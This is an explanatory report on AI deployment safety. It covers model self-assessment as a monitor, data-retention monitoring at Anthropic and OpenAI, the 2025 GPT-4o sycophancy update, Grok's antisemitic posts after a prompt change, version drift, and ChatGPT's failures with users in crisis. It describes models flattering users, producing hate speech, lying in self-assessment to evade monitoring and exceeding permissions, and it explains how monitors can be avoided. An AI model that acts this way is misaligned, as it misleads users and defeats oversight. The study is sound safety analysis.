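### Can a model judge its own conversation?

Self-assessment relies on the same model that may just have given a harmful answer. O'Shei (2026), a software developer, calls this a circular dependency in the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. If a prompt misled Claude when it wrote the answer, that prompt is still in its context when it assesses the conversation. A small, separate classifier is less able to interpret a conversation, but it is isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate.

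One reply is that assessing is a different task from answering. Claude has its finished answer to work from, and its training for this step rewarded correct reports rather than helpful answers. Anthropic also keeps its separate classifiers and adds self-assessment to them. O'Shei expects companies to want both, with fixed controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of".

The published recall doesn't answer the objection, which concerns conversations in which Claude complied, because it may also include conversations in which Claude refused. Those should be easy to flag, since Claude has already recognised the danger. Suppose Claude refused in 60 of 100 harmful conversations and complied in 40. If self-assessment flagged 57 of the refusals and 21 of the conversations in which Claude complied, its recall would be 78% overall but only about 53% where Claude had helped. The form records whether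 Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate the two rates separately.

In one test, using a model's self-assessment to block responses in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, because an attacker whose request is blocked learns at once that the wording triggered the system and can try something else. The effect of this feedback is hard to separate from the effect of errors the model makes in both its answer and its assessment.

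Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly for later review, so attackers don't know whether Claude has flagged them or what priority it gave the conversation. However, they still get their answers. A review the next day can still prevent most of the harm from a fraud that runs for weeks, provided someone acts on the flag. It is too late if someone needed only one answer, so the most dangerous subjects still require classifiers that block.

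Misconduct by the model itself is harder to detect. Self-assessment has caught agents exceeding their permissions, but a model that deliberately deceived its user could also lie in its self-assessment. The separate classifiers and human investigators matter more in that case, because their judgement doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

### OpenAI's monitoring of outside use

OpenAI also treats both users and models as possible sources of harm. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. For models that outside users can access, OpenAI aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment, meaning model behaviour that neither the developer nor users intended. It combines alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

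This resembles the arrangement in the GPT-6 Astra system card, but the November publication gives more detail on coverage. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Because the commitment for outside customers covers only "most" uses, a user who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to look for the unmonitored ones.

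Privacy agreements are one obstacle to complete monitoring. Some businesses use AI models on condition that the provider doesn't keep their conversations, and a provider can't search for patterns in conversations it has deleted.

### Monitoring customers whose data the provider does not keep

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can still run a classifier on each request, but it then discards the text. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want ZDR because strict rules govern who may see their information.

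In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. From 9 June, it kept all prompts to these models and their responses for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Little changed for consumers, whose conversations it already retained for safety purposes. Anthropic promised that employees could read a business customer's conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented copying and logged every access. After 30 days, the company would delete the data, except any that an investigation or the law required it to keep.

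Many businesses still objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that customers found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information under this rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that a business that lets another company store its data, however carefully, may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Some information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, is also subject to rules about who may review it, and an Anthropic employee would not qualify.

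Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026 as a compromise and opened a public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login.

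If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, so the customer can pass it to its other security software without spreading confidential text. The team can then look up the conversations in its own storage and decide what to do. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and Anthropic can't use them to train models or classifiers.

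On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays within the provider's environment. This is good for privacy, but detection then depends on several companies running the same safeguards correctly, and somebody has to check each company.

The company behind the AI development tool MindStudio objects to the name "zero data retention" and calls the arrangement "closer to zero data custody", because Anthropic keeps permission to read what the customer stores. The criticism of the name is fair, since the text still exists for a period and software that Anthropic designed reads it. Anthropic replies that no person outside the customer's organisation reads the text, and that detecting attacks across sessions requires storing data somewhere. This probably resolves most of the problem for a bank worried about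 other people seeing its files, but a customer who wants no automated analysis of past conversations would still object.

The design works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a criminal has stolen an employee's login or an AI agent has broken into an internal database, and its own staff can find out what happened more quickly than Anthropic can. But if the organisation is responsible for the misuse, it receives the flag about its own conduct. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organisations, so the design depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks them.

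Anthropic's wider monitoring also has drawbacks. Self-assessment has helped the company improve its other classifiers, but conversations under the new arrangement can't serve as training material. Investigators may also find it harder to recognise a campaign that uses accounts at several companies, because each company holds only part of the evidence.

Anthropic relaxed the old rule before the new system was ready. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available to them. The older safeguards for these customers check each request separately, so in the meantime Anthropic accepted the same gap in monitoring that had led it to require retention in June.

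OpenAI faced the same conflict. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor use of its most capable models without retaining customers' prompts and responses.

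## Updates that changed behaviour after testing: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

Monitoring for misuse is meant to find users who are doing something wrong. In two cases in 2025, users were behaving normally and the problem came from a change the developer had made. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. About ten weeks later, xAI changed some of the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then posted praise of Hitler on the social network X.

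### A reward for answers that users liked

GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for each update, the company's engineers test many small training adjustments separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The update of 25 April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

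One change was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning. OpenAI rates each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and it now added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If rᵢ is an answer's score on one signal and wᵢ is that signal's weight, a simple version of the total reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.65 to 0.62. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.66 to 0.60. This modest change makes training favour the flattering answer, even though nobody intended to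 reward flattery.

Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Memory also made the problem worse in some conversations, though OpenAI found no evidence of a general effect. The company called this an early assessment, so the new signal is a likely cause but may not be the only one.

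According to OpenAI, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them.

### Why each check passed the update

Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

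OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user, though they also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks whether to quit a job is neither malicious nor obviously in danger, so bad advice to that person could easily pass these tests. OpenAI also measured some other faults, including hallucination and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

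OpenAI next ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI measured their reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence it had just used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training and the test will favour it. The A/B test was therefore a poor independent check, for much the same reason that Yang's similar AI judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions.

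A short trial is also bad at detecting slow harm. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. For example, a user may enjoy being told that a poor business plan is brilliant and not discover the problem until a year later.

Human testers came closest to catching the problem. Experienced OpenAI staff talk with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because its quantitative results were good and the testers' concerns were vague. It has since called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. People who spend hours with a new model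 often dislike something about it, and a company that held back a release over every such remark would release very little.

### The rollback and the new release process

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal data. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

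Monitoring after release caught the problem that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI, which had the older version ready, restored it within days. It probably helped that the behaviour was conspicuous enough for users to complain. If the same shift had been spread over five updates, users would have found each new version much like the last.

The company then changed its rules for approving a release. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only a rough measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also said it would:

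- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback
- in some cases, offer an early version to users who volunteer to try it
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations (it hadn't announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle)

The sycophancy tests are the most concrete of these measures and should catch the same fault if it returns. The rule about testers' judgement matters more for unfamiliar faults, but it will work only if managers are willing to delay a launch without quantitative evidence.

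### How old instructions changed Grok

OpenAI's emergency fix on the Sunday night changed ChatGPT's behaviour by changing its instructions, leaving the model's weights as they were. At xAI that July, a change to Grok's instructions made its behaviour worse.

Grok replies to users' posts from its own account on X. The model's input includes its standing instructions and the posts in the thread. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code that runs before the model, and the update added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

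The next day, Grok produced antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". It sometimes made Nazi references that no user had asked for. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its "core values" and to reinforce whatever users had already written in the thread, including hate speech.

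xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt. On the evening of 8 July it also said that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. This suggests that Grok had no effective filter on its replies that day, though a guard model of the Llama Guard type would have been well suited to catching praise of Hitler.

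### Why a test of the weights could not cover the Grok change

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". One can write the rate of harmful replies as

H = Σₓ D(x) · P(harmful reply | θ, s, x)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the instructions, and x for the thread and the user's message. D(x) is the share of requests that take the form x. An evaluation estimates H for one θ, one s and a chosen set of x. If xAI had tested the model under its intended instructions and measured one harmful reply in 10,000, that result could have been accurate on the afternoon of 7 July. By midnight s had changed, which changed P for every thread, so the estimate no longer applied to the deployed product.

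xAI's statement is only partly convincing, though. None of the three passages mentions Jews, Hitler or any other target of hatred. A model with stronger trained-in safety might have been blunt, matched the tone of a thread and still declined to praise Hitler. Testers could have learned something about this weakness beforehand by running the same weights under many different instructions, including rude ones. But they can't try every instruction that someone might later add, by accident or on purpose.

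The surest way to test this change was to run a few hundred hostile threads through the whole updated system and check the replies before Grok posted anything in public. The developer also has to recognise that a change to supporting code needs such a test. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar problem, because a setting outside the model determined whether the filters worked.

### Grok's image editing

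In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January, and within three days X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Both regulators are asking whether X assessed the risk before making the change, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) and PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok.

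Neither case had ended by early December 2026. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the British case to X's duties on illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year. It had not yet issued a provisional finding. Also on 14 October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said the people had not consented.

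### How much versions of one model can differ

GPT-4o and Grok made the news because the changes were so visible. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, looked for less obvious ones. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5, with the default system prompt and very little randomness. The models are now long out of date, but the comparison is still a useful example of how to measure such changes. These are the results for GPT-4:

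| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle) correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
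| Answers questions that need several facts, as part of an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8, though a rise of six answers could partly be chance. When the researchers put the same questions inside a widely shared jailbreak, GPT-4's answers fell from 78 to 31, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 100 to 96. By June, refusal tests from March would have been too pessimistic about GPT-4 and, if anything, too optimistic about GPT-3.5.

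Some of the largest changes came from formatting. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as delivered, although the code itself had improved. In the agent test, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't use.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the way many people read the paper. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it gets from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust by fine-tuning. A model may still be able to do something it no longer does in response to a particular prompt.

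Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the paper, which tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The apparent collapse in the model's mathematical ability was therefore a change in its usual guess.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the table gives the revised result. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so only the March version clearly beat that score.

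Most of the disagreement comes from the different composite numbers used in the two tests. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly 95% of composite numbers have such a factor and more than half are even. A model that checks a few small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' numbers and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March version therefore probably actually checked some numbers for small factors.

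The June version may have been able to do that work too. It mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, so these results do not establish a loss of capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that behaviour changed a great deal in three months. They point out that users and businesses spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work, and that an update can break a product built on those prompts even if the model is as capable as before.

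The distinction between capability and behaviour is less reassuring for safety. If a model can refuse a dangerous request but no longer does, the user still gets the answer. GPT-4 probably kept the ability to answer the 16 sensitive questions it stopped answering, so a later update or fine-tuning by a customer could make it answer them again.

Outsiders can sometimes detect an update from test scores alone. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month. They changed noticeably from March to April and from June to July but stayed fairly stable in between, which suggests a new version each time. On one reading test, the score fell from 58.07% to 48.20% in a month. But such tests can't show what the developer changed, because a different refusal rate could come from new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter.

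### What regression testing can and cannot catch

Software companies have long used regression testing for this problem. After each change, they rerun the same tests to find anything that has stopped working. The method also works for language models, with some adjustments.

An operator can often keep a model's weights the same by choosing a dated snapshot instead of an alias such as "latest", which moves to each new release. Even with a snapshot, the instructions, the filters and the documents that the model searches can change. In *Version Drift*, the blogger tairc therefore recommends retesting after a change to any part of the system instead of simply once a month. Under that rule, the old instructions that reached Grok would have triggered a test, provided xAI knew that its update had brought them in.

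The test can also change. If a company replaces the AI model that grades the answers, the score may change even though the product hasn't. The company can correct for this by keeping the old answers and having the new grader mark them again.

A model's answers vary by chance, so the tester also needs to know how much they differ when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for the opinion poll by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance would explain.

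Averages can hide much of the damage. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Let a be the share of questions that went from right to wrong, b the share that went from wrong to right, and c the share that went from one wrong answer to another. Then

a − b = 4.2

a + b + c = 12.2

If c is 0, a is 8.2 and b is 4.0. If b is 0, a is 4.2. Between 4 and 8 of every 100 questions therefore went from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 points on the same exam, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so by the same calculation up to 14 in every 100 could have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes will be due to chance, but a hospital that used the model for one specialty would still want to know which questions were affected. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly argues that aggregate scores and one-off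 pass marks increasingly obscure how AI systems behave.

Detecting a small change in the rate of a rare failure requires a large test. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests before an update and 2% after it. A tester would need about 2,300 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With the 100 questions that Chen and colleagues used, an increase from one failure to two could not be distinguished from chance.

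Even thousands of test prompts are too few to reliably catch very rare failures. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week, the same fault would appear 50,000 times a week. A company can find such a fault before it reaches everyone by releasing an update to a small share of users first and monitoring their conversations, as long as it measures something other than user satisfaction.

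None of OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o measured sycophancy, so more prompts would not have helped. Regression tests cover only behaviour that someone has already thought to check. tairc therefore suggests keeping one set of tests fixed, so that results remain comparable between versions, and changing another as new failures and uses appear. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process in this way, after the failure. The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

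## Long conversations and users in distress: ChatGPT

Some people who brought personal problems to ChatGPT were in crisis, and some came back to the same subject for months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safety training.

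### Why length matters

OpenAI wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", but it did not explain in detail why. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so the change must come from the text. Each answer depends on everything written so far, including the model's own earlier answers. A plausible explanation is that if the examples used in safety training are mostly short, a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike any of them, and the tendency to answer carefully may not carry over.

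Long conversations would be riskier even if nothing degraded, simply because they contain more replies. If each reply has a probability p of going badly wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001, the chance is about 1% over 10 replies and 26% over 300. If p rises to 0.01 after the first hundred replies, the chance over 300 becomes 88%. A test that grades only the reply to an opening message would measure 0.1% in both cases, so it could not detect the increase.

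OpenAI also described a weakness in the classifiers that block harmful responses, which had let some content through, usually because they underestimated its severity. A classifier that examines messages one at a time is especially likely to make this mistake, since "I've made up my mind" could be about a new job or about suicide. Google's probes for cyberattack requests had similar trouble with attacks spread over several turns.

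### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. By their account, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

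He was using GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before the update that made the model flatter its users.

The family's most important allegation about monitoring is that OpenAI's own system detected the danger. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the suit, the moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. PPC Land reports that the suit also alleges that no safety protocol ended a conversation or redirected Adam to human help.

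The suit also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This total is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate harmful replies from helpful ones, such as those recommending a suicide hotline.

OpenAI answered the complaint in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its position that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

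Even if a court accepts the figure of a hundred referrals, it would not settle whether the safeguards worked, because a model can recommend a hotline many times and still give a dangerous answer later. OpenAI had described this failure in August. The flags alone would also not prove that ChatGPT caused the death.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI meant ChatGPT to respond to users who discuss self-harm. The Raines allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language.

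On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that the parties could deal with shared evidence and legal questions together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file more. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

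### From a flag to a response

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the system recorded no flags at all. The Raines allege nearly the opposite, a system that recorded hundreds of flags without acting on them. The earlier formula for the protection a classifier gives, coverage times recall, therefore needs a third factor. If q is the share of flags that lead to a suitable response in time, then

share of dangerous moments handled = c · r · q

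With full coverage and 95% recall, the system handles 57% of dangerous moments if q is 0.6. If q is 0, it handles none, and better detection makes no difference.

Judging each message separately can lose useful flags. If the confidence scores in the Raine suit were accurate probabilities, at least 100 or so of the 181 messages scored above 50% would have contained self-harm content, and the chance that all 181 were false alarms would be practically zero. Confidence scores are often less accurate than that, but a system that added up the flags on an account would still have had strong evidence, even if it treated each message as uncertain.

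How certain a system should be before it acts depends on the action. Let B be the benefit of acting when the danger is real and C the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

C / (B + C)

If showing a hotline number to someone in danger does 99 times as much good as showing it unnecessarily does harm, the number should be shown whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. A mistaken call to the police can do serious harm, so the threshold for calling them should be much higher. With a single threshold for every response, the system would show the hotline number too rarely or call the police too often.

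OpenAI has added several responses between those two. In September 2025 it began testing a system that switches sensitive conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). Parental controls introduced that month include safety notifications about a teenager's use. In May 2026 the company began to offer adults a similar option. A user can nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify after automated detection and a check by trained reviewers (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). This protects only adults who have nominated someone.

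### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people are affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the users active in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, which allows a conversion into people:

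| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total.

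At this scale a rare failure affects many people. If ChatGPT gave a seriously harmful answer to one in a thousand of the users in the first row, that would be 1,200 people every week. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 people from that row, and probably none who got such an answer. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so if the percentage in the first row stayed the same, that row would represent about 1.35 million people.

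To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining signs of crisis and describing good and bad responses. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, which OpenAI then used to analyse real traffic. The company calls the results initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, because signs of crisis are so rare that even small differences in measurement matter.

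The formula behind the base-rate problem explains why. If π is the true share of users in crisis, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share it flags is

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

and so

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users. The true number then depends heavily on error rates that are very hard to measure:

| Recall | False-positive rate | True share | People, at 800 million users |
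|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30% | 2,400,000 |

These error rates are invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected its estimate for false alarms. The company acknowledges in a footnote that useful recall requires some false positives, and compares the task to screening for a rare disease. The first row of its estimates also leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide. These numbers don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since people already in distress may turn to it for support.

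### Clinicians as graders

OpenAI released the October figures with results for a new version of GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, giving advice or rating responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. OpenAI also ran automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and estimated the change in real traffic:

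| Area | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Automated test, August GPT-5 | Automated test, October GPT-5 | Fewer non-compliant answers in traffic since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% | 80% |

The automated scores are the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's taxonomies. All three methods showed an improvement, but its size varied. In the first area, non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a drop of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in traffic. The clinicians' percentages aren't directly comparable with either figure because they use a different baseline, the older GPT-4o.

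OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. This choice may also have exaggerated the improvement. If it picked cases that the August model had failed, that model's low score is partly due to the selection, and almost any other model would do better on them.

The August model's 27% shows how far GPT-5 still was from what OpenAI wanted. The figure OpenAI had reported in August, at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, didn't show this because it only compared GPT-5 with an earlier model.

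Clinicians are better placed than engineers to judge these answers, but two of them reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. By chance alone, they would agree 50% of the time if each called half of the answers undesirable, and 68% if each called a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. An automated score of 97% therefore measures how well a model follows OpenAI's written standard, on questions where experts using their own judgement disagree about one time in four.

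OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models now cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Its release process did not cover emotional reliance at the time of the April update.

### Testing a whole conversation

OpenAI also tested its models on long conversations based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. The failure rate this implies depends on what the 95% measures. If it is the share of conversations without a failure, one in twenty of these difficult conversations contains a failure. If it is the share of good replies, a conversation with 20 risky moments would contain at least one failure 64% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

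Testers can build such an evaluation in two ways. They can take a finished conversation and ask the model for the next reply, which is easy to repeat after every update. But the earlier replies then come from a different model, and the new one might have steered the conversation elsewhere. Testers can also have a second AI model play the user and react to each answer. This tests the model's effect on the whole conversation if the simulated user behaves like a real person in distress, which is hard to check. OpenAI announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

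Some risks become clear only across separate chats. A person may mention a suicide plan on Monday and ask an apparently unrelated question in a new chat on Thursday. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier. OpenAI measured that the summaries improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary can affect later conversations in which the user gives no cause for concern.

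OpenAI made these measurements of its own product. An outside test in October 2026 was much less favourable. Common Sense Media, a US child safety group, found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Teenagers and the promised safety report

OpenAI had begun rolling out that version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It has stronger safeguards and parental controls, but TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that age prediction and automated protections still have limits. The software uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. A teenager it mistakes for an adult gets the adult version, without the stronger safeguards.

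On 30 October OpenAI announced further restrictions, mainly about violence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. For users of any age, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. By contrast, the Raines ask in their lawsuit that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

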